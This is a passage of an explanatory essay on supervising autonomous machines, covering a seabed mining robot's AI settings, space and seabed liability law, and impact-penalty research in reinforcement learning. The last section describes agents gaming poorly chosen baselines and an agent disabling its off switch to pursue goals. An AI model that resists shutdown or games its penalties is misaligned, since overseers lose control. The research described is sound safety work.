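When the Authority's secretariat checked the statement for completeness, it asked BGR for many missing details, including how ready the machine was, which sensors it would carry, how the crew would launch and recover it, and "overall system control". The secretariat also asked for the size and shape of the sediment plumes, several years of data on sea surface temperature and productivity, and the names and qualifications of the people who had worked on the assessment.

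The description of system control is one of the most important parts of the document for a machine that chooses its own actions. It should explain what the robot does if its cameras cloud over, who can stop it, and how long a stop command takes to arrive. BGR submitted the statement while the company was still building Eureka III, so the assessment predicts the behaviour of a machine nobody has yet observed. The timing may also explain some of the gaps.

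The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examined the statement in July 2026 and sent BGR further questions. It aims to finish the review during the first part of its next session, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026). That session falls in 2027, the year of the test. The Commission reviews a statement for completeness, accuracy and statistical reliability, then recommends whether to include it in the contractor's programme. None of these criteria limits how many animals the AI may fail to recognise.

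### How much sediment

In January 2026 Oliver Gunasekara, the chief executive of Impossible Metals, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Eureka III would disturb about 46 kilograms of sediment an hour, compared with 52,500 to 56,000 for Patania II. He acknowledged that the lower figure comes from an outside firm's modelling, which the company still has to confirm with a live test (Gunasekara, 2026, *Testimony of Oliver Gunasekara*).

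The figures differ by a factor of more than 1,100, but one Eureka III would collect far less than a tracked machine. Impossible Metals' *Scientific Community Input on Eureka III Test in BGR Contract Area*, a record of the 2024 consultation, says it would take about 20 robots to match one crawler. Together they would disturb 920 kilograms an hour, about a sixtieth as much as Patania II. This comparison is rough, because Patania II was a prototype and a commercial crawler would presumably collect and disturb more. Even if the model were wrong by a factor of ten, the robots would still disturb much less.

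The test may not establish how much sediment the machine lifts. When a scientist asked whether the monitoring could measure this, BGR said it could not do so directly. BGR will measure the concentration of sediment in the water and use photographs to see where it has settled, so anyone who wants a figure in kilograms an hour will have to calculate it from those measurements.

### What the AI leaves behind

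Gunasekara told the committee that the robot uses image recognition to identify visible life on nodules and leaves those nodules untouched. Using visible life as a proxy misses many of the animals that depend on nodules, and some of these omissions are deliberate. At the 2024 consultation, a scientist asked about small, very common animals such as sponges, which grow on a large share of nodules in some places. The company replied that it would use information from BGR to train the AI not to avoid these animals, so the robot would pick up the nodules they grow on.

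There is a case for that choice, because removing some members of a very common species is less likely to wipe it out than removing the last few of a rare one, and a robot that spared every sponge might have little left to collect. But it requires knowing which animals are common. Rabone and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 90% of the animal species recorded in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone had no scientific description. Two sponges that look the same to a camera may belong to different species, one common and one rare.

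Other animals are too small to see or live out of sight. For its baseline surveys, NORI (2022) counted animals longer than 20 millimetres separately from those above a quarter of a millimetre, which it sieved out of the top ten centimetres of sediment. A camera above the seabed might detect the first group but would miss nearly all of the second, which included the animals in the NORI-D study. Eureka III might well spare most of these sediment animals, but only because it hovers and barely digs, not because of its AI. An auditor would test the protection that comes from hovering by measuring sediment, and the protection that comes from the AI by checking what the robot picked up.

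The company has also given several figures for how many nodules the robot will leave behind. Impossible Metals (2025) described the two test modes and the economic model on its public consultation page.

| Figure | Share of nodules taken | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Test mode 1, two days | 90% | 10% |
| Test mode 2, two days | 50% | 50% |
| Economic model, early 2025 | 70% | 30% |
| Testimony to Congress, January 2026 | About 10% | About 90% |

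The gap between the test modes is deliberately large, because scientists had advised the company that a small one would not produce a detectable difference in damage. They also warned that each mode needs at least three replicates, which is difficult in four days. The Authority's summary of the current impact statement gives the area, dates and number of arms, but no percentage, so it doesn't show whether BGR and the company have kept these modes.

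The testimony is harder to reconcile with the economic model. The company may have changed its plans, or the two percentages may refer to different areas. If robots take 70% of the nodules from one-seventh of a contract area and leave the rest untouched, 90% of all its nodules remain. By that measure, a dredge that stripped every nodule from a tenth of the area would also leave 90%, so the figure would not measure how selectively the robots pick.

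If the robots took only a tenth of the nodules wherever they worked, they would have to cover far more ground. BGR puts the density at the test site at about 18 kilograms of nodules per square metre. At that density, robots taking 70% of the nodules would cover about 79 square metres to collect a tonne, and robots taking 10% would cover about 556. Gunasekara said the company could leave 90% of the nodules and remain profitable. Running the published test modes would not show whether this is true, because both take at least half of the nodules.

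A specification would have to name the area as well as the percentage. Anyone with photographs from before and after could check a rule such as "At least 30% of the nodules must remain in every 100-square-metre plot that a robot enters."

### Checking a setting that software can change

The share of nodules to take is a setting in the robot's software, and the confidence level at which the AI decides that a nodule carries an animal probably is too. An operator could change either setting between dives without visibly changing the machine. An impact statement that describes the settings for a four-day test therefore doesn't guarantee that the same ones will be used in production years later.

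The two settings also affect each other, because nodules that the robot leaves to protect animals count towards the percentage it was going to leave anyway. If it is set to collect 70% of nodules, it can leave up to three in ten because of animals without collecting fewer than planned. At 90%, it can leave only one in ten. The company has said that the robot would leave more than the programmed share where protected animals are abundant. In such places, an operator would have a financial reason to make the robot's recognition of animals less sensitive.

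BGR will monitor the 2027 test from the German research ship Sonne, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *Impossible Metals Collaborates with BGR to Test Hovering Selective Harvesting Robot*. BGR's photographs of the seabed can show how many nodules disappeared, regardless of how the software was set. If the photographed plots are chosen at random and the robot picks fairly evenly, a sample of 1,000 nodules would give the share left to within about 3 percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 30% from 10%.

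BGR is separate from the manufacturer but has a stake in the result. It holds the exploration contract, and according to Greenpeace it has argued that successful tests will strengthen investors' confidence in deep-sea mining. It has also told Greenpeace that its data on mineral deposits could one day be sold to an investor. This stake is a reason to publish the photographs so that others can repeat the count. It doesn't make BGR's measurements wrong, and BGR's work on Patania II with independent researchers was published in a scientific journal.

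Photographs are less useful for checking how well the robot recognises animals, because many animals are small and some move. Inspecting the nodules it brings up is a better test. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 nodules with protected animals on them. If it recognises 95% of these, it could wrongly lift up to 50. If someone lowers the sensitivity so that it recognises only 80%, it could wrongly lift up to 200. An inspector examining the cargo would see the difference, though some animals will have broken off during the journey. The inspector would need a list of the protected kinds, agreed before the dive.

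Commercial mining would make independent checks harder. Gunasekara told Congress that the system needs no support vessel, which lowers its cost but leaves no second ship nearby from which to monitor it. Companies may also refuse to hand over their software. In July 2026 the Commission complained that some contractors were already withholding data as confidential or as intellectual property. A contract could avoid much of that dispute by specifying results instead of software settings. It could require the company to leave a minimum share of nodules in each plot and cap the number of protected animals per tonne brought up. The company could then change its software freely, and an inspector could check its work using a random set of seabed photographs and a sample of the cargo.

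## Supervision, inspection and liability

A contract can limit how many protected animals a mining robot brings up, but the limit achieves little unless someone inspects the cargo and someone is held responsible for a breach. Treaties place these duties on states, and none on the robot itself. States pass their duties on to companies through statutes, licences and contracts.

### The state behind the machine

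The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Under Article VI, a company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

Under general international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private persons do. The legal scholars Massingham and Stephens write that Article VI broke new ground by tying private ventures to a state. A government whose satellite is damaged can therefore take the matter up with another government, even if a small company caused the damage.

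Authorisation is a single decision made before launch, usually a licence. Supervision has to last as long as the activity does, but the treaty does not specify what supervision involves. It sets no minimum number of reports and does not require a live radio link. The treaty also does not define the "appropriate" state, which can be unclear when a company from one country launches from a second and runs its satellites from a third.

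Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object must also "retain jurisdiction and control" over it. This seems to mean that the state must keep the legal power to give the object's operator orders. It can hardly mean that someone must always be able to steer the object, since a dead satellite stays under its state's jurisdiction even though nobody can command it.

### Due diligence on the seabed

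The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised on what a state owes when it sponsors a seabed contractor in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The treaty requires sponsors to "ensure" that their contractors comply, which the judges unanimously interpreted as a duty of conduct, not of result. This duty, known as due diligence, requires a sponsor to do its utmost to secure compliance, but not to guarantee it.

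The standard rises with the risk, so a sponsor must take more care over mining than over exploration. It also changes as knowledge changes, so measures that were diligent ten years ago may no longer be enough. The chamber included the ship's discharge of waste water among the activities a sponsor must oversee, because leaving it out would have exempted some of the most hazardous work.

According to the tribunal's summary, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), this duty requires a sponsor to keep laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the contract runs. A private agreement with the company is not enough, and the sponsor's environmental rules can't be weaker than the Authority's. Anyone can look up whether a country has passed such a statute, but it is much harder to tell whether its officials enforce it.

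A sponsor has to pay only if it failed in its duty and that failure is proven to have caused damage. Suppose a collector causes damage that would cost $500 million to repair, but the company has only $100 million. If the sponsor took all the necessary measures, it owes nothing, and $400 million remains unpaid. The chamber suggested that a trust fund could cover such gaps.

A duty of conduct suits a machine whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, because an auditor can check which tests a state required and which limits it imposed. But victims bear the loss when a carefully supervised machine still does harm. Article VI is stricter because it also makes a state responsible for whether its companies' activities conform to the treaty.

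### Supervising a machine that decides alone

Space law has always dealt with remote machines. Von der Dunk (2025) observes that it treats technology as something that helps people act, and names AI as the possible exception. A spacecraft that follows a script fits this view because a person wrote each step. If an onboard model makes its own plans and one of its actions goes wrong, no person chose that action.

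Legal writers mostly agree that the state's duties continue in that case. Martin and Freeland argue that states must authorise and supervise private missions that use AI, and call for risk assessments and safeguards before complex missions begin. *Space AI* (2025) accepts that the treaty still applies but finds its application unclear when an onboard AI's unexpected decision contributes to an accident.

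*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) adds that distant missions may use technology that few state agencies have. Regulators could face this problem well before anyone leaves the solar system. A regulator without the staff to understand a company's model has to rely on the company's own description of it. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) considers technical standards, soft law, and existing rules for aircraft and ships as possible solutions.

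Article VI does not require a state to watch each decision a machine makes, and no state has ever supervised a Mars rover that way. A regulator could instead approve a set of limits, require the operator to report after each contact how close the machine came to them, and require new approval for major software changes. New approval may matter most for learned systems. If a satellite receives twelve new versions of its model in three years, it no longer runs the software that was tested for its licence.

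### What an outsider can observe

Supervision depends on evidence, and the four regimes differ greatly in who can collect it.

| What the rule concerns | Who can check it | When | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite's orbit | Anyone with radar or telescope data | As long as it stays in orbit | Whether its tanks and batteries are empty |
| Spores on a lander | A second laboratory with access to the hardware | Before launch | Contamination at the destination |
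| Damage to the seabed | Mainly the contractor, sometimes visiting scientists | During expeditions | What happens between expeditions |
| Predictions in an impact assessment | Anyone can read them, but testing them takes access to the site | After work starts | Effects that nobody monitors |

Debris rules have the best evidence because several independent parties track the same objects. The United States and France run their own radars, and the company LeoLabs has radars in Texas, New Zealand, Costa Rica, the Azores and Western Australia (Chen, Pal and colleagues, *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, 2026). Two US agencies licensed LeoLabs' catalogue in December 2025. A regulator can therefore buy evidence the operator had no part in producing.

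Even this evidence covers only large objects. Chen and colleagues put the number of tracked objects at about 47,280. Model estimates are about 68,450 objects larger than 10 centimetres and 1.5 million between 1 and 10 centimetres, so trackers follow only about 3% of objects larger than a centimetre. If an untracked object disables a satellite, the satellite's owner will probably never learn who owned the object.

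Inspectors cannot repeat a measurement on a lander after it launches. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives states the right to visit each other's equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But nobody can travel to Mars to swab a rover, and the article does not cover satellites in orbit.

Outsiders can follow a seabed mining ship by satellite but can't see what its collector is doing four kilometres below. Scientists found the tracks from 1979 still there 44 years later. An inspector could use such tracks to prove that a machine had entered a closed area, but by then the animals would be dead and the company might no longer exist.

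### Reports, inspectors and recorders

Most supervisors rely on reports because reports cost little and can cover a whole year's work, but the operator writes them, which is a weakness. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree to inform the UN and the public about their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so each state decides how much to disclose. The Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission can question gaps and inconsistencies in contractors' annual reports, but it will rarely find an incident that a contractor left out.

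In July 2026 the Authority's Council tried to give these reports more force. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Council asked the secretary-general to keep naming the contractors whose performance needs attention, and urged their sponsors to explain what they had done about non-compliance. Naming a contractor costs the Authority almost nothing, and it can hurt a company that is looking for investors.

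Inspectors can obtain evidence that a contractor did not select. Exploration contracts already oblige companies to let the Authority's inspectors board their ships, where they can examine equipment, logs and cargo. They don't have to examine everything. If a robot breaks a rule on a share *p* of its dives and an inspector checks *n* dives at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

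If breaches occur on 5% of dives, an inspector who checks 20 dives has a 64% chance of catching at least one, and an inspector who checks 59 has a 95% chance. The calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise a breach, and that the company keeps honest records and does not know beforehand which dives the inspector will choose.

Remote electronic monitoring replaces some of these visits with instruments that record what the machine does. A 2019 draft of the Authority's mining regulations would have required every mining ship and collector to carry a system that logs the date, time and position of its work. Inspectors can tell from such a log whether a collector crossed a boundary, but not where the plume went or how many animals died.

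The recorder sits on the operator's own machine, so the regulator needs protection against false entries, such as a sealed device or a second source of data. A collector connected to a ship by a pipe can't be far from the ship's tracked position, which gives a rough check on the log. A free-swimming robot such as Eureka III has no such connection, so an inspector would have to compare its log with photographs of the seabed.

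Shared data let other scientists do some of the checking. The Authority keeps contractors' environmental data in a database called DeepData, where researchers can compare neighbouring sites and notice a baseline that looks wrong. Some breaches, such as an undeclared change to a robot's software settings, do not show up in these data, and perhaps only the operator's engineers will know about them. In July 2026 the Council discussed a draft policy to protect whistle-blowers, which Germany wanted to cover exploration as well as mining. The Council's president asked for written comments, and the policy remained a draft.

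### Who pays for damage

The 1972 Liability Convention, formally the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, sets two standards. If a space object causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable. The victim's government must show that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the object damages another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

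A launching state is one that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. The same object can therefore have several launching states, and the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

The claim goes through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If the governments haven't settled a year later, either can demand a three-member commission. Its award binds them only if both agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

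The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of property. Bacteria that spread through the ice of Europa would harm no one's property, so no state could claim compensation. A company that leaves a dead satellite in a busy orbit owes nothing under the convention until the satellite hits something. Liability therefore can't replace contamination budgets or disposal rules, which apply before any loss occurs.

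Because claims run between governments, the company that designed the machine may pay only part of the cost. Chen and colleagues explain that US launch companies must insure against claims by outsiders up to about $500 million, or as much as the market will cover. The federal government covers claims above that, up to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation. This protects victims and makes launches affordable, but it gives companies less financial reason to prevent the rarest and largest accidents.

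### Cosmos 954 and Iridium 33

In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million, of which Canada claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, this is the only time a state has invoked the convention.

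Canada's position was as strong as a claimant could hope for. Everyone knew whose satellite it was, the debris lay on Canadian soil, and absolute liability meant Canada did not have to explain why the satellite had failed. It still recovered only half of its claim. Nobody had been injured, and the two governments could have argued for years about whether the cost of searching for debris counts as damage, which the settlement did not resolve.

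Claims for damage in orbit are much harder to make. On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, collided almost 800 kilometres above Siberia and produced more than 2,000 fragments large enough to track. Both owners were known within hours, but neither government brought a claim under the convention.

The American side could have argued that Russia was at fault for leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit. But Cosmos 2251 had stopped working in 1995, seven years before the IADC published its first debris guidelines, and it could not manoeuvre. Russia could have replied that Iridium 33 was able to move and didn't. Iridium would have answered that public forecasts predicted a miss of more than 500 metres and ranked many other encounters that week as closer. A Russian rocket had also launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur, which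 arguably made Russia a launching state for both satellites.

Chen and colleagues call fault-based liability in space "nearly inoperative in practice" and blame the difficulty of identifying the object responsible. The 2009 collision suggests that better tracking would not be enough. The identities of the objects were never in doubt, but there was no agreed standard of careful behaviour that one side had clearly broken.

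Voluntary rules may now supply a standard for judging fault. If an operator received good data showing a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 and did nothing, a claimant could point out that the industry's own code calls for a manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000. A commission would not have to accept that as proof of fault, but it could use the code's threshold as a starting point.

### Fault when an AI made the choice

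An operator could use its machine's autonomy as a defence. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit*, the operator would argue that the AI did something nobody had programmed or could foresee, that the operator had taken all due care, and that no fault therefore caused the collision. In *Autonomizing Outer Space* (2025), the lawyer Alex Li warns of unfair outcomes. One state might escape liability for autonomous actions it had set in motion, while another might have to pay for actions it had no control over, merely because it had provided the launch site.

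An operator may be unable to foresee a particular mistake but can foresee that a learned system will make some, which weakens the defence that the mistake was unforeseeable. A claimant could therefore look for fault in people's earlier decisions, such as launching without adequate tests or giving the model direct control of the engine with no independent check. Li proposes standards of care written specifically for AI systems, which would make such failures easier to prove.

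Autonomy makes less difference to liability for damage on the ground. Li cites Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, who expect no particular difficulty because a state is absolutely liable for such damage however independently its satellite behaves. Li would re-examine that rule out of fairness to the state. The case for keeping it is that nobody has to reconstruct why a model acted as it did, which may be impossible if the model burned up with the satellite.

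### Penalties under national licences

A licensing authority has less to prove than a claimant under the convention. It only has to show that a company broke a rule or licence condition, even if no damage followed.

In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to license four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up. Each was about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick, and the FCC doubted that radars could track them reliably. Swarm launched them anyway the next month, on an Indian rocket. It later agreed to pay $900,000 and to notify the FCC before future launches. In 2019 the FCC licensed the company's planned fleet of 150 satellites.

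The FCC had refused because outsiders might not be able to see where the satellites were. A regulator can do the same for any remote machine, withholding permission until the operator shows that others will be able to check what the machine does.

The FCC issued its first penalty for space debris in October 2023, against Dish Network. In 2012 Dish had promised to retire its television satellite EchoStar-7 to an orbit 300 kilometres above geostationary altitude. Ten years later the company found that the satellite had too little fuel left, and it got only about 122 kilometres above that altitude, still inside the protected belt. Dish admitted the breach, paid $150,000 and accepted a compliance plan. It pointed out that the satellite was old enough to be exempt from the general rule on disposal orbits, but its own disposal plan had become a condition of its licence.

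This limit was easy to enforce because it was a single altitude that anyone with tracking data could check. The $150,000 fine was small, however. An operator earning $1 million a month from an ageing satellite would lose less than five days' income, so keeping the satellite in service too long could still be profitable. The company's need for FCC approval of its next satellite is probably the stronger deterrent.

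No one was penalised for putting tardigrades on Beresheet, the lander that crashed on the Moon in April 2019. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American organisation, had supplied an archive of human knowledge for the flight and added thousands of dried tardigrades without telling SpaceIL, the Israeli group that built the lander. The foundation's founder revealed this months after the crash. Israel and the United States, which hosted the launch, had both relied on what the participants declared.

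Carrying the tardigrades probably broke no numerical limit, since COSPAR sets no spore limit for ordinary missions to the Moon and asks mainly for documentation. The failure was incomplete documentation. A reviewer who reads only a list of contents cannot discover an item left off it, so finding the tardigrades would have required inspecting the archive itself before launch.

### The inquiry into Nauru Ocean Resources

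The Seabed Authority's most serious attempt at enforcement concerns Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, two subsidiaries of The Metals Company. Another subsidiary's US application covers many of the same areas as the Authority's contracts. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. NORI replied that the decision was unlawful.

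In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that it needed "specific attention" for possible non-compliance and asked for more information by the end of May. NORI asked which facts and rules the questions were based on. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the chair of the Legal and Technical Commission answered that the Commission was not in session. In June the two contractors took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the chamber's first contentious proceedings.

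On 18 July the judges unanimously declined NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, but they found a real and imminent risk to NORI's right to a fair procedure. They ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedure and questions, and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. The judges said they may review whether the Authority treats a contractor fairly, but not how it uses its discretion. The International Seabed Authority (2026) stressed afterwards that the order had not settled the merits of the claims.

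NORI's 15-year exploration contract, signed on 22 July 2011, was about to run out, and the Council extended it in the same month as the order. The extension lasts five years and keeps open a path to a mining application, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. France, Germany and several other members insisted that the approval not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry. Greenpeace warned that companies would take the lack of consequences as permission to act outside the Authority.

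Greenpeace's objection has some merit, but the Authority had not yet found a breach, and the chamber's order required due process in both the extension and the inquiry. A challenge might have overturned a refusal based on unproven suspicions. The Council gave the Commission until the end of its 2027 session, about two years after the inquiry began, to supply the missing explanations.

This case differs from the Dish case largely in how the duty is specified. Dish had promised 300 kilometres and reached 122. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) quotes the Authority's letter to NORI, which refers to "direct or indirect actions" and to a duty to act in accordance with the "multilateral legal framework". No instrument can measure whether a contractor has met this duty. The Authority has to settle what the duty requires, and whether a contractor is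 responsible for another company in the same group, before it can decide whether NORI broke it.

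## Mathematical measures of impact for AI agents

Lawyers can argue about what a duty as vague as the one in Nauru Ocean Resources' contract requires. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid such arguments by defining impact as a number that an AI agent can calculate and keep small. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns which actions earn the most in total. The designer rewards the program for doing its task and subtracts a penalty for changing anything else. If the penalty worked, the designer would not have to list every vase, socket and wall that a robot should leave alone.

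### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed an impact penalty for very powerful AI systems. They worried that such a system might pursue a simple goal destructively, for example by shutting down the internet to stop spam. Their baseline for measuring impact was the world in which the AI had never been switched on. They suggested sending the switch-on signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so that this world would have a definite probability and the AI could reason about it.

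The AI would then predict millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, once assuming it exists and once assuming it doesn't. The penalty would be the largest difference between the two sets of predictions in the probability of any combination of values. The quantities don't have to matter in themselves, because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. Using probabilities keeps unpredictable accidents out of the penalty. If the AI cooks breakfast for a capricious voter whose vote then decides a close election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have foreseen it, so its two sets of predictions stay almost the same.

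Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a form that an agent can apply at every step:

score = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the task reward for the step, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, *s*′ is the baseline state, and *d* is the distance between the two states. The weight *β* is the number of points of reward the agent loses per unit of distance.

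A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot crossing a room saves only a little time by walking through a vase, so a modest penalty is enough to make it go around. But a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them.

### Three baselines for one conveyor belt

Suppose a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it. The belt also carries a vase, left there by mistake, that will fall off the end and break. A robot earns 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt. The distance *d* is the number of objects, out of two, whose condition (whole or gone) differs from the baseline, and *β* is 2. Both objects reach the end of the belt at the same time, and scoring continues for 10 more steps.

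If the baseline is the starting state, the robot loses points unless both the vase and the sushi stay whole. A robot that saves the vase and lets the customer eat the sushi loses 2 points on each of the 10 steps and finishes with 30. If it also takes the sushi away from the customer, it keeps all 50, so this baseline rewards the robot for blocking a harmless change.

One possible baseline is the world in which the robot never acts, where the sushi is eaten and the vase breaks. Under this baseline, the robot loses 2 points for every step the vase it saved stays whole. It scores higher if it collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt. If the vase then breaks one step later than in the baseline, the robot finishes with 48 points.

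The third baseline is the world in which the robot does nothing from this step on. For each action, the designer compares what would happen if the robot took it and then stopped with what would happen if the robot stopped now. The robot loses points for each action only once. It loses 2 points for saving the vase and would lose 2 more for putting it back or taking the sushi.

| What the robot does | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: robot never acts | Baseline: robot stops now |
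|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase, leaves the sushi | 30 | 30 | **48** |
| Saves the vase, takes the sushi away | **50** | 10 | 46 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back | 12 | **48** | 46 |
| Nothing | −40 | 0 | 0 |

Seabed biologists face the same choice when they decide whether to compare a mined site with its own past or with a reference area.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in two tiny simulated worlds, one with the sushi and one with the vase, and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. Without a penalty, the agents scored 0.8 and 0.98 respectively. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either of the two best distance measures took the sushi away and scored 0. With the never-acting baseline, several versions of the penalty made the agent put the vase back, which also scored 0. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than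 no penalty. Only the third baseline worked in both worlds with every distance measure.

The third baseline fails where stopping is dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. A satellite in a crowded orbit has the same problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty. Under the scoring used in the conveyor belt example, closing the door would even add another 2 points to the penalty, because it changes what happens to the vase.

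Designers want the robot to close the door but not to put the vase back on the belt, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline distinguishes the two cases. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, suggests a compromise in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions and compares the whole sequence with doing nothing. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but no reason to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on.

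### Distance as lost options

Counting changed objects treats an object that someone can easily put back the same as one that is gone for good. Measuring how hard it would be to return to the baseline distinguishes the two, but a single irreversible change then brings the penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking 99 more.

Krakovna and colleagues' answer was relative reachability, which measures how many other states an action puts out of reach. In a world without chance events, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is *γ* multiplied by itself once for each step of the shortest route. The discount *γ* is a number slightly below 1, and *R* is 0 if there is no route. The distance is the average loss of reachability over all *n* states:

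*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

For example, suppose a room has a crate that can stand on the left or the right and a vase that can be whole or broken, which gives four possible states. In one step, the robot can slide the crate either way or break the vase, but it can't mend the vase. At the start, the crate is on the left and the vase is whole. With *γ* = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

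| State to reach | After doing nothing | After sliding the crate | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate left, vase whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Crate right, vase whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Crate left, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Crate right, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Sliding the crate loses 0.1 in the first row and 0.09 in the third, so its penalty is 0.19/4 = 0.0475. Breaking the vase loses 1 and 0.9 in the same rows, so its penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475, ten times as much.

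The exact calculation is impractical in larger worlds because it requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. Twenty objects with two positions each have about a million possible states, which gives about a trillion pairs of states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a short list of other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue those goals:

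penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*x*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in the current state *x* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing during this step.

In the same room, one goal gives a point for each step that begins with the vase whole, and the other gives a point for each step that begins with the crate on the right. A point at each step counts 0.9 times as much as a point at the step before, so a point at every step forever is worth 10. If the robot does nothing now, the goals are worth 10 and 8.1. If it slides the crate, they are worth 10 and 9, and the penalty is 0.9. If it breaks the vase, they are worth 1 and 8.1, and the penalty is 9. The designer can make the penalty independent of the units by dividing it by 18.1, the total value after doing nothing, which gives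 about 0.05 for sliding the crate and 0.50 for breaking the vase.

Both measures make the vase ten times as expensive as the crate. With a discount of 0.99, the ratio would be a hundred.

Sliding the crate incurred a penalty even though it made a goal easier to achieve. Relative reachability, as defined above, ignores such gains. Turner and colleagues counted them because an agent that expects people to switch it off can better achieve almost any goal by disabling the switch. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for doing so.

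Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. Their full method, with 30 randomly generated goals, passed all five tests, including the one with an off switch. Relative reachability, with the never-acting baseline and only losses counted, passed three. It failed the off-switch test, as did a version of their own method that counted only losses. In a test where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent the damage, although none was about crates. This is probably because an irreversible change affects many goals at once.

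### The SafeLife experiments

Researchers can learn little about larger environments from grid worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) therefore introduces a game with far more possible states, based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop in complicated ways. In SafeLife, an agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones, then leaves through an exit. Fragile green patterns block its way, but the reward does not depend on them. Some boards also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

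To measure side effects, the researchers compared the board after the agent had acted with the board as it would have developed without the agent. Because spawners make the future random, they sampled 1,000 later states in each case and calculated how much living pattern would have to move, and how far, to turn one average board into the other. They kept this measure out of the training so that agents couldn't learn merely to satisfy the test.

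The agents were small neural networks. Some trained with no penalty and others with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. Each agent played 100 boards of each type 10 times. The scores below are fractions of the maximum possible score.

| Task | Weight of the penalty | Task completed | Green patterns disturbed | Yellow patterns disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 35% | – |
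| Create patterns, no spawners | 1 | 42% | 21% | – |
| Create patterns, no spawners | 2 | 27% | 13% | – |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0 | 76% | 27% | – |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 1 | 70% | 19% | – |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 2 | 53% | 10% | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
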